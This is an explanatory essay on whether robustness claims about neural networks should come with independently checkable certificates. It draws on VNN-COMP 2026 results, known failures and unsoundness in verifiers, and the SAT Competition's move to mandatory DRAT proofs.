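# Should neural network robustness claims require checkable certificates?

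## Robustness claims and why half of them are hard to check

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A proof covers every input in a stated set, not just the inputs somebody tested, which is why the method appeals to engineers who want to put neural networks into aircraft, cars or medical devices. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs, and since 2020 their developers have entered them in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Thirteen tools took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

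A verifier can report that no small change to a photograph alters a network's answer. That report is hard to confirm because it covers more altered photographs than anyone could try. Some verifiers now also write a certificate, a file that a small separate program can use to confirm the report. The competition's organisers have named compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal, and journals and regulators could require them too. Whether any of them should require certificates depends first on what a robustness claim asserts and how much of it an outsider can already check.

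### Local robustness

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant, and puts the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b) = \max(b, 0)$$

When $b$ is positive, the neuron is active and outputs $b$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the output of a ReLU network is therefore a linear function of its input. The difficulty is that $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

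Interest in robustness goes back to the discovery that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can switch that answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of a car's vision unit that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Local robustness is the absence of such switches near one given input. Write $\hat{x}$ for the given image, $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $\hat{c}$ for the class that wins on $\hat{x}$. The network is locally robust at $\hat{x}$ if, for every image $x$ and every class $c$ other than $\hat{c}$,

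$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f_{\hat{c}}(x) - f_c(x) > 0$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, is the limit on it. The difference on the right is the margin by which the original class beats its rival. (Cordeiro and colleagues use a more general form, in which the outputs may move by no more than some small amount. For a classifier, what matters is that the winner stays the same.)

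A picture of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Researchers often set $\epsilon$ at 2/255, which lets each value move up or down by two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person would still see the same frog. Even if the values could move only in whole steps, up to $5^{3072}$ pictures, a number with more than 2,100 digits, would lie within that radius. Verifiers usually treat the values as real numbers, which makes the set infinite.

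### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

An instance of the verification problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The network is stored in ONNX, a common exchange format. The specification is written in VNN-LIB, a small formal language for stating which inputs and outputs to consider. Translating into these formats carries risks. Cordeiro and colleagues show a robustness specification for a small image that grows from a one-line formula to a couple of thousand lines. They also point out that the verifier examines the exported copy of the network, which may not match the original exactly. Time limits are short. In the 2026 competition, the limit was 100 seconds per image for one set of CIFAR-100 networks and 20 seconds per case for a set of small text classifiers.

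The specification describes a violation, and the verifier searches for an input that fits it. For the frog, that would be a picture within the radius for which some other class scores at least as high as *frog*. The names of the verifier's answers come from logic. *Sat*, for satisfiable, means that it found a counterexample. *Unsat* means that none exists, so the property holds. *Unknown* means that the verifier stopped without deciding, typically because it ran out of time.

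The strongest tools of 2026 reach these answers by combining two techniques. One of them, bound propagation, computes a guaranteed range for the output without trying any inputs. The crude way pushes ranges forward through the layers, but ignores that neurons share inputs and may never reach their extremes together. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, use linear bounds instead. If the input $b$ of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$, then the output lies above the line $\alpha b$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and below the line $u(b-\ell)/(u-\ell)$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how the tool substitutes such lines for each ReLU, working back from the output to the input, until it has a linear lower bound on the margin. For example, the toy margin $F(x)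 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.25$, for $x$ between −2 and 2, has a true minimum of 0.25, so it is always positive. Plain ranges guarantee only that $F$ is at least −1.75. With linear bounds, $(x+1)/2$ lies below the first ReLU and $(x+2)/2$ above the second, so the $x$ terms cancel and $F$ is at least −0.25. This still doesn't prove that $F$ is positive, and no other choice of lines would give a better bound.

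Branch and bound overcomes this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. In the toy problem, we can split at $x = 0$. In the left half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero, so $F$ is at least 0.25. In the right half, both neurons are active and $F$ is exactly 1.25. Both values are positive, so the verifier can return unsat after one split. On real networks, a verifier splits either the range of an input or the state of a neuron, which is active in one case and inactive in the other, and keeps splitting wherever the bound is inconclusive. The cases form a tree, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. Before splitting, it runs a gradient-guided search for a counterexample and then one pass of bound propagation, which take less computation.

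Two properties describe how far to rely on such a program. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as the toy example shows. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered unknown would be sound. Branch and bound can be complete, but Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple linear specifications, and that the tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Even when the algorithm is sound, a bug or careless rounding in the program can produce a false unsat, and verifiers have returned false unsats in competition.

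### Evidence for sat, and the lack of it for unsat

If a verifier returns sat for the frog, it also returns the altered picture. Anyone who has the network can run it on that picture and see whether the answer changes, without trusting the verifier or having a copy of it. VNN-COMP's organisers do this with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. Because computers round their arithmetic, a picture almost exactly on the border between two classes may fall on either side depending on the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule of theirs removes this problem, but it concerns a single picture that anyone can examine.

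An unsat answer is a claim about infinitely many pictures, and it comes with no comparable evidence. A thousand random samples that all keep the class of frog prove very little, since a violation may occupy a tiny corner of the set. A second verifier would provide better evidence, but it may time out, and if it agrees, that may be because of methods or software the two tools share. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, both use bound propagation with branch and bound, and both list a licence for the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that "unsat has no evidence". On the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN returned 1,182 sat answers and 1,982 unsat answers, so an outsider could not directly check about 63% of its results.

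The asymmetry is partly mathematical. For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" answer always has short evidence, in this case a single picture. No known form of evidence for a "no" answer is short in every case, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. Evidence for "no", or unsat, therefore has to record in some form why each branch of the search failed, so it can get long. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this evidence may need a great deal of memory even for small networks.

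### The certificate as a remedy

A certificate is a record that the verifier writes while it works. A separate program, the checker, reads the certificate together with the network and the specification, then accepts or rejects it. The checker does not need to search. It only confirms that the recorded cases cover everything and that each one rules out a violation. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), this should help because checkers are typically simpler programs than verifiers and therefore much easier to inspect.

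Certificates shrink the trusted computing base, meaning all the code and hardware that must be correct for the conclusion to hold. For a bare unsat answer, that includes the whole verifier and all its optimisations. For an answer with an accepted certificate, it includes only the checker and whatever the checker relies on. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* puts leading verifiers at about 20,000 lines of code and its own checker at about 800. The comparison somewhat understates the code that must be trusted, because the checker uses Gurobi for its arithmetic, but the verifier itself no longer has to be trusted. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) go further in *TorchLean*, a system for checking neural network proofs inside the proof assistant Lean, which uses outside verifiers only to produce certificates and does not rely on their verdicts.

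A certificate can confirm one answer on one instance, and if the verifier returns "unknown", there is nothing to certify. A valid certificate does not show that the verifier is free of bugs, and a rejected one does not show that the network is fragile, since the verifier may have reached a true conclusion but logged it incorrectly.

### Certified accuracy and certification

Machine-learning papers use "certified" in a weaker sense. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also returned unsat at a stated radius. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255. The test set has 10,000 images, so the certified accuracy represents 6,604 unsat answers from α,β-CROWN. The verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit on another 658 images.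 If it made no mistakes, the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The lower bound relies on all 6,604 unsat answers being right, and reporting a certified accuracy does not require a file that would let anyone check them.

Regulators use "certificate" in yet another sense. To an aviation authority, certification is the process that ends in formal approval of a product, and a certificate is the document that records the approval. Robustness may be one part of an applicant's case. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP because it expects to need approval from certification authorities for products that contain neural networks, and it calls assessing their correctness and robustness a crucial step towards that approval. A regulator might approve a product based on unsat answers that have no checkable certificates, and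 having thousands of checked certificates for a network doesn't mean that a regulator has approved it. From here on, "certificate" always means the checkable file.

### Who might require certificates

VNN-COMP's organisers currently ask for evidence only with a sat answer. They could award points for an unsat answer only when their checker accepts the entrant's certificate. The obvious precedent is the SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logical formulas, which made this change years ago. Requiring certificates risks losing entrants whose tools cannot write them, but without certificates the competition risks a wrong ranking.

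A journal or conference could require authors to publish certificates for the robustness results they report. For the CIFAR-10 network above, that would mean 6,604 files for a single number in a table. Authors often already release their code and networks, so readers can rerun the same verifier, but a bug that produced a false unsat the first time will most likely produce it again.

A regulator could accept a verifier's results as evidence only if the assessor can check them independently. In the Collins Aerospace benchmark, for example, networks estimate the remaining working life of a mechanical component, and the robustness questions concern how far that estimate can move when sensor readings shift by between 5% and 40%. If the verifier produces certificates, the assessor could run the checker without reviewing the verifier's 20,000 lines of code. Otherwise, the assessor has to find another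 reason to trust the verifier or rely on the applicant's word.

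## Wrong answers from verifiers and how the competition catches them

Without a certificate, an assessor must rely on the verifier's track record. That record comes partly from researchers who try to fool verifiers, and partly from VNN-COMP, a public competition where tools regularly give conflicting answers. Nobody knows how often unsat answers are wrong, because an error is discovered only when someone finds a counterexample.

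### Proofs undone by rounding

The early attacks on verifiers exploited computer arithmetic. A verifier usually reasons about a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. In standard double precision, which holds about 16, adding 1 to $10^{17}$ gives $10^{17}$ again:

$$(10^{17} + 1) - 10^{17} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (10^{17} - 10^{17}) + 1 = 1$$

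If a verifier adds up the same terms in a different order from the network, the two can reach different answers.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks to trigger this kind of error. They tested the networks on MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a general optimisation solver, and it computed a robustness radically different from the networks' actual robustness. They also used the method to build a backdoored network that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the image, and the verifier missed the backdoor. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they conjectured that others were possible.

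Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a verifier can give a wrong answer on an ordinary trained network too. They adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the proven region for an image that the network misclassified when run on ordinary software. They also got a wrong answer from CROWN, the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN grew out of, but had to construct a special network to do so. Bound propagation usually leaves slack between its guaranteed margin and the true one, so a rounding error matters only if it is larger than the slack. A complete verifier such as MIPVerify can prove robustness right up to the true margin, so even a small rounding error can make its answer wrong.

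Tools handle rounding differently. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it accounts for floating-point error on CPUs. They don't say this about GPUs, and they entered it on a machine that had one. α,β-CROWN's developers list both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic as options.

False proofs can also arise without rounding errors or an attacker. In 2024 a rival team, α,β-CROWN, discovered that Marabou, which took third place that year, was unsound on a benchmark of small vision transformers. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), Marabou translated these networks into a problem for Gurobi, which could then report that no solution existed where the testers expected counterexamples. Marabou's developers were still looking for a fix when the report came out.

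### How the competition scores an answer

VNN-COMP groups its instances into benchmarks, each a set of related problems. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer (sat or unsat), loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for an unknown, a timeout or a crash. Its score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's, or 0 if its points total is negative.

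For most instances, the organisers don't know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to prove it. Suppose one verifier returns unsat for the frog and another returns sat with an altered picture. The organisers run the network on that picture. If another class wins, the sat answer is correct and the tool that returned unsat loses 150 points. If *frog* still wins, the sat answer is wrong. If no tool submits a picture, every unsat answer for the frog earns 10 points, whether or not it is true.

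The outcome therefore depends on what counts as a valid counterexample, and the organisers tightened this rule in 2026. Earlier editions accepted an input that broke the specification's limits by a small fixed tolerance. A network can be robust for every pixel change up to 2/255 and fail just above that, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample could exist for the same instance. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its limits exactly. If the network's output then violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any unsat answer for that instance. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools' unsat answers. If it falls short by more, the counterexample is incorrect.

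This is a sensible compromise, but it still lets two contradictory answers score. The adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track has 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with 34 unsat answers on it, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each, with no incorrect results for any tool. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, tools must have earned points for both a proof and a counterexample on at least one instance. Under the rules, this can only happen if the counterexample was a near miss. In exact arithmetic, either the proof or the counterexample is wrong, and the scoring does not determine which.

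The check also runs on the processor of the machine the entrant chose, so the verdict on a borderline picture could in principle depend on the hardware as well as the software.

### The incorrect results of 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools returned incorrect results on the main track, 1,135 in all. This total mixes two kinds of failure. Some tools may have returned unsat for a property that was false, which is the error certificates are meant to catch. Others returned sat with a missing or invalid counterexample, which the organisers could detect just by running the network.

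The published totals only partly separate false proofs from bad violation claims. An incorrect result on an instance that other tools proved must be a bad violation claim, but one on an instance with a real counterexample could be either. Where the strongest tools settled every instance of a benchmark, subtracting the totals often shows which kind of instance an incorrect result fell on, provided that the counterexamples credited to those tools were exact and not near misses.

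| Tool | Incorrect results | Where | What the totals imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 on safeNLP | Largely invalid counterexamples, according to its author |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | At least 65 on instances with a real counterexample; either kind |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | Mostly undetermined |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Undetermined |
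| ACT | 10 | 7 on Dist Shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | The 3 were false violation claims; the 7 could be either kind |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | Both on instances with a real counterexample; either kind |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | On an instance with a real counterexample; either kind |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Undetermined |

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. It is an early, one-person project by David Shriver, who writes that a last-minute bug in the code for writing out counterexamples made some of them invalid and contributed to the poor result. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since Agate earned points for 254 unsat answers but got no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark. On a set of power-grid networks, Agate had 15 incorrect results, but α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at least eight of those errors were claims that a property was violated when it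 actually held. The 955 incorrect results are therefore not all evidence of false proofs.

The twelve tools other than Agate gave 180 incorrect results and about 24,100 credited answers, or fewer than one incorrect result per hundred credited answers. At least three of the 180 were false violation claims by ACT on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. The competition therefore caught at most 177 false unsat answers from these tools, and possibly far fewer.

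NeuralSAT and nnenum together gave 140 incorrect results on SafeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 small text-classification problems, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled every instance without an error. The new rule for inputs may be part of the reason. SafeNLP's inputs are points inside narrow boxes, and a search for counterexamples tends to end at the edge of a box, where rounding can push a point just outside. Before 2026, a tolerance would have allowed such points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same version of NeuralSAT's code as the 2026 report does, and NeuralSAT came second in 2025. This explanation is still a guess that only the tools' individual answers could confirm.

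Whatever their cause, these errors kept NeuralSAT out of third place. It answered 963 of the safeNLP instances correctly, which earned 9,630 points, but lost 12,900 for the 86 it got wrong, so it scored 0 on the benchmark. If it had answered unknown on those 86, it would have scored 89.2, raising its overall score from 1,725.5 to 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6.

### Unsat answers that nobody refuted

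The burden-of-proof rule exposes a false unsat answer only if another tool finds a counterexample. In four of the main-track benchmarks, which have 484 instances in total, no tool found one, so a false unsat answer there could not have lost points. α,β-CROWN gave 401 of its 1,982 unsat answers, about a fifth, on these four benchmarks.

The vision transformer benchmark is one of the four. The α,β-CROWN team, who proposed it, had removed every image for which an intensive search found a counterexample and those that simple bound propagation could verify. Ladner and colleagues repeat the team's warning that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat on all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN did so on 123, and no other tool on more than 111. ACT got the full 100 points, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5.

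ACT's answers may all be right. Its developers added a check that runs the network on sample inputs and can reveal a faulty bound when an output falls outside it. But ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and it solved far fewer instances than α,β-CROWN on other image benchmarks, such as 49 against 160 on the CIFAR-100 networks. An outsider cannot tell whether the extra 77 proofs come from a real advance or a bug. The benchmark also resembles the one where Marabou was found to be unsound two years earlier.

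Relying on rival tools to expose a false unsat is risky even when a counterexample exists, because it can be hard to find. In a benchmark of networks trained to be robust, Vibecheck found a counterexample to one property in about four seconds. No other tool found one, including α,β-CROWN, which ran out of time. If another verifier had returned a false unsat for that instance, the competition would have caught the error only because Vibecheck took part.

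SobolBox returns unsat answers without proving them. It picks evenly spread sample inputs, uses optimisation to look for the highest and lowest outputs, and returns unsat if the range it has found contains no violation. Bound propagation computes a range that the output cannot leave, but SobolBox's range spans only the outputs it has found, so a violation may lie outside it. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still gave 204 of them 10 points each, the same as for a proof. Most appear to have been right, since 195 came from benchmarks where stronger tools settled every instance and agreed with SobolBox. Its two incorrect results were both on cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, and reduced its score there from 95 to 0.

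SobolBox isn't the only tool that returns unsat without a proof. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, usually computes guaranteed output sets, but for larger networks its developers added conformal prediction, a statistical method that provides only a probabilistic guarantee. NNV placed fifth with 1,028 unsat answers, and the competition report doesn't show how many relied on this method. Both teams disclose their methods in the tool descriptions, but the results table puts all unsat answers in one column, so a user who reads only the table won't know that some may lack a proof.

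Vibecheck raises a different problem. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people get an AI model to write, often without reading the code closely. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no incorrect results. The same team's older verifier, nnenum, solved 1,378 instances and had 58 incorrect results.

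The results show no sign that the AI-written verifier is less reliable than the others, and by this measure it did better than most. But 1,947 of its answers were unsat, and the usual reasons for trusting such answers are weaker here. People trust an established verifier partly because its algorithms have been peer reviewed and its developers know the code well. Vibecheck's developers describe its central branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". A certificate would matter more for such a tool than for an older one, because a checker works the same way regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

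### Benchmarks with known answers

Problems with known answers can expose a verifier's mistakes without relying on rival verifiers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU as a source of such problems because verifiers, like other software, may contain bugs. He generates random logical formulas, 50 that can be made true and 50 that cannot, in which each clause joins three variables or their negations. He turns each formula into a small ReLU network with one input per variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and the second is positive whenever an input is not 0 or 1. A violation, with the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, exists exactly when the formula can be made true.

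Four tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, answered all 100 of the benchmark's formulas correctly in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that its author entered as a baseline, had 14 incorrect results. Only the 50 satisfiable formulas test soundness, because a verifier can't return a false unsat on the others. The worst it can do on those is submit a bad counterexample, which the organisers would catch anyway. NNV and n2v found all 50 violations but never returned unsat, so their lack of errors on the benchmark doesn't show whether their proofs are sound.

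SoundnessBench makes the test harder by hiding the violations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*. They train a network to misclassify a chosen input within the perturbation radius and to resist ordinary attacks, so that the usual searches fail to find the planted counterexample. The testers therefore know that an unsat answer is false without consulting another verifier. Their collection exposed real bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers, as well as bugs they had inserted to test the method.

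The 2026 competition used a version with 60 instances on two networks, and most tools missed most of the hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, but no other tool found more than 14, and CORA and SuperSimple found none. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed, and lost first place on that benchmark as a result.

However, the organisers scored both benchmarks like all the others, without using the known answers, so a verifier lost points for a false unsat only if some tool found the planted violation. If α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had not competed, many false unsat answers on SoundnessBench could have earned 10 points each. Ladner and colleagues want to explore using known answers as ground truth and evaluating soundness more rigorously.

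That change would take little effort and would improve the competition, but it would catch only some bugs. Both 2026 benchmarks use only ReLU networks built from standard layers, so they don't contain the softmax and products of two variables involved in Marabou's failure. The original SoundnessBench work covers a wider range of networks, including transformers, and future editions could too. Even then, a false unsat on a planted instance would prove that a verifier has a bug, but a verifier could pass with bugs that the test didn't trigger. Developers can also fix the bug that a public benchmark reveals and leave others in place. An assessor would still have to assume that a verifier tested on these constructed problems works equally well on the network in the product.

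## How the SAT Competition came to require proofs

The SAT Competition, which began in 2002, had the same problem with unsat answers. Its entrants, SAT solvers, look for a satisfying assignment, a choice of true or false for each variable that makes a formula true. An unsat answer means that none exists. In hardware and software verification, a satisfying assignment usually exposes a bug, so engineers hope for unsat.

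For years, the competition handled unsat answers much as VNN-COMP does now. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) counted an unsat answer as wrong only if the formula was already known to be satisfiable. Such an answer disqualified the solver, which is a heavier penalty than VNN-COMP's 150 points.

### The first attempts, 2005 to 2011

The early proofs used a rule called resolution. A small formula shows how it works:

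$$(a \lor b)\land(a \lor \lnot b)\land(\lnot a \lor c)\land(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$$

Each bracket is a clause, a list of literals (variables or negated variables), at least one of which must be true. All four clauses must hold. Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. Because $b$ can't be both true and false, the clauses $(a \lor b)$ and $(a \lor \lnot b)$ together imply $a$. In the same way, the two clauses with $c$ imply $\lnot a$. Combining $a$ with $\lnot a$ leaves the empty clause, which no values can satisfy, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A resolution proof is a list of such steps.

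Van Gelder, in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, describes the 2005 competition's verified-unsatisfiable track as the first known attempt to have solvers write proofs for a checker that somebody else had written. The proof format gave the two parent clauses and the result of every step in full, so a checker could test each step on its own. Van Gelder calls writing such a checker an undergraduate exercise. He wanted it that simple because people eventually have to trust some program, ideally one they can read and understand.

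Only one solver, zchaffSE, had any success in the 2005 track, and its proofs were extremely long. Van Gelder traced the length to the solver's procedure for turning its record of a conflict into resolution steps, which could take exponentially many steps in the worst case. After he corrected this, some results improved by factors in the thousands. The 2005 track was therefore a poor guide to whether proofs were practical.

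The organisers repeated the track in 2007, with more entrants and more success, but proofs were still huge. In later experiments with solvers and problems from 2007, Van Gelder's checker verified proofs of up to 1,611 gigabytes by reading them from disk, while other checkers could handle only proofs that fitted in memory, usually 2 to 8 gigabytes. In 2011 the certified track was still experimental, with no prizes or official ranking, and main-track entrants did not have to produce proofs.

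### Reverse unit propagation

Proofs became practical once solvers could leave out most of the detail. Van Gelder's reverse unit propagation (RUP) format, which generalises an earlier idea by Goldberg and Novikov, allows this. It suits conflict-driven clause learning, the method the leading solvers use. The solver tries values for some variables and follows the consequences until a clause fails. It then records a learned clause, which rules out the combination of values that caused the failure. A RUP proof lists the learned clauses in the order the solver found them, ending with the empty clause.

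The checker has to confirm that each clause on the list follows from the ones before it. It assumes that every literal in the new clause is false and works out what that forces by unit propagation. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true, and setting it may force others. If propagation makes every literal in some clause false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause must hold and the checker adds it to the formula.

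For the formula above, a RUP proof needs two lines:

1. The clause $a$. The checker assumes $\lnot a$. Then $(a \lor b)$ forces $b$, and $(a \lor \lnot b)$ forces $\lnot b$. This is a conflict, so the checker adds $a$.
2. The empty clause, which contains no literals to assume false. The clause $a$ makes $a$ true, so $(\lnot a \lor c)$ forces $c$ and $(\lnot a \lor \lnot c)$ forces $\lnot c$. This conflict needed no assumption, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the proof is complete.

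In the file format, the variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ become 1, 2 and 3, a minus sign marks a negation, and each line ends in 0. The whole proof is:

```
1 0
0
```

Every step concerns only true and false, so a SAT proof involves no rounding. A neural network verifier cannot avoid arithmetic so easily.

### From three formats to one

In 2013 the organisers added certified unsat tracks, with their own medals, alongside the ordinary ones. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2013) lists three accepted proof formats and compares the main two. Resolution proofs were quick to check, but they could exceed the 100 gigabytes of disk space allowed, and it was hard to change a solver to write them. RUP proofs were typically small, and a developer could add them with about ten lines of code, but checking them could take too long. The third format, a variant for solvers that explore a tree of cases, converted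 easily into RUP.

According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), all entrants chose a format based on RUP, and in 2014 the organisers moved to a single format, DRAT (Delete Resolution Asymmetric Tautologies). The competition did not return to resolution proofs. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), no recent participant had shown any interest in them because they were too complicated to produce and took up too much space.

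DRAT extends RUP in two ways. The first is deletion, the "D" in the name. A solver learns many clauses and regularly discards those it no longer needs. If it logs these deletions, the checker can drop the same clauses and has fewer to search at each step. In the example, once $a$ holds, the clauses $(a \lor b)$ and $(a \lor \lnot b)$ are redundant, so the solver could add `d 1 2 0` and `d 1 -2 0` after the first line. A RUP proof with deletions is called DRUP.

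The "RAT" part covers clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose a solver introduces a new variable $x$ as shorthand for "$a$ and $b$" by adding the clauses $(x \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot b)$, $(\lnot x \lor a)$ and $(\lnot x \lor b)$. None of them follows from a formula that never mentions $x$, so a RUP check would reject them even though they only define $x$. The RAT rule lets the solver add a clause if it contains a literal for which resolving the clause with every clause containing the opposite literal produces only clauses that pass the RUP check. The first clause passes because no clause contains $\lnot x$ yet. Resolving $(\lnot x \lor a)$ with the first clause gives $(a \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot b)$, which is always true, and $(\lnot x \lor b)$ passes in the same way.

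### When the main track began to require proofs

Sources disagree about when the organisers extended the requirement to the main track. Heule, Järvisalo and Suda (2019), in *SAT Competition 2018*, date the change to 2014. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving*, give 2016. On their 2020 page, the organisers announce that "this year" they will require proofs from everyone in the main track, which reads as if the rule were new.

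The rules of each year show that the SAT Competition began requiring proofs in its main track in 2016. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2014) asked for proofs only from solvers in the pure unsat tracks. These were three of the thirteen tracks in SAT Competition's *Description of the Tracks* (2014), and were separate from the tracks that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems. That description also says that a problem counts as solved only with a complete certificate, which may explain why the requirement is sometimes dated to 2014. But SAT Competition's *Description of the Tracks* (2013) has the same sentence, and in both years the rules required proofs only in the certified tracks. In 2015 the organisers held a smaller event, the SAT Race. In 2016, as Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) describe in *SAT Competition 2016*, they abolished the separate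 tracks for satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems and counted an unsat answer in the main track only if their checker, DRAT-trim, accepted a DRAT proof of it.

The 2020 wording doesn't show when the rule began. SAT Competition's *Description of Tracks* (2018) already required proofs in the main track, and the "this year" sentence still appeared in the 2022 edition of SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, evidently because the organisers had reused an old page.

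The SAT Competition took eleven years to go from its first proof track to requiring proofs, and the consequences of a rejected proof grew more severe over that time.

| Year | Who had to write proofs | Accepted proofs | Consequence of a rejected proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Entrants to an experimental track | Several formats | None, as the track had no ranking |
| 2013 | Entrants to the certified unsat tracks | Resolution, DRUP and a variant for tree search | The problem did not count |
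| 2014 | Entrants to the certified unsat tracks | DRAT | The problem did not count |
| 2016 | Everyone in the main track | DRAT | The problem did not count |
| 2018 | Everyone in the main track | DRAT | The problem did not count |
| 2020 | Everyone in the main track | DRAT, as text or binary | The solver moved to a track without proofs |
| 2026 | Everyone in the main track | Proofs for any of three checkers | Disqualification |

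In 2016 the organisers introduced the No-Limits track, which accepted unsat answers without proofs, partly to accommodate solvers whose techniques were hard to express in DRAT.

### What the proofs cost

The organisers increased the disk space for the certified tracks from 50 to 100 gigabytes, but in 2014 a few runs still produced larger proofs. They responded with a binary version of DRAT, which takes up about a third of the space.

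Proofs took more computation to check than to write. RUP and DRAT proofs are short because they don't record which clauses produce each conflict. The checker has to find those clauses by repeating the unit propagation for each clause it checks, which may mean searching millions of clauses. In 2018 a solver had 5,000 seconds for each problem, and the checker had 20,000 seconds for each proof. Heule and colleagues report that the checker still failed to finish 104 proofs, 96 because it ran out of memory at 24 gigabytes and eight because it ran out of time. The main track had 41 solvers and 400 problems, and almost all proofs passed.

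Entrants lost points because of these failures. The 2018 winner, MapleLCMDistChronoBT, got credit for 96 unsat answers and lost six more because the checker ran out of resources. Such losses could decide a medal, since only two problems had separated first place from third in 2016. For 2020 the organisers raised the checker's time limit to 45,000 seconds, nine times the solving limit. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that DRAT-trim ran out of time in only a few cases.

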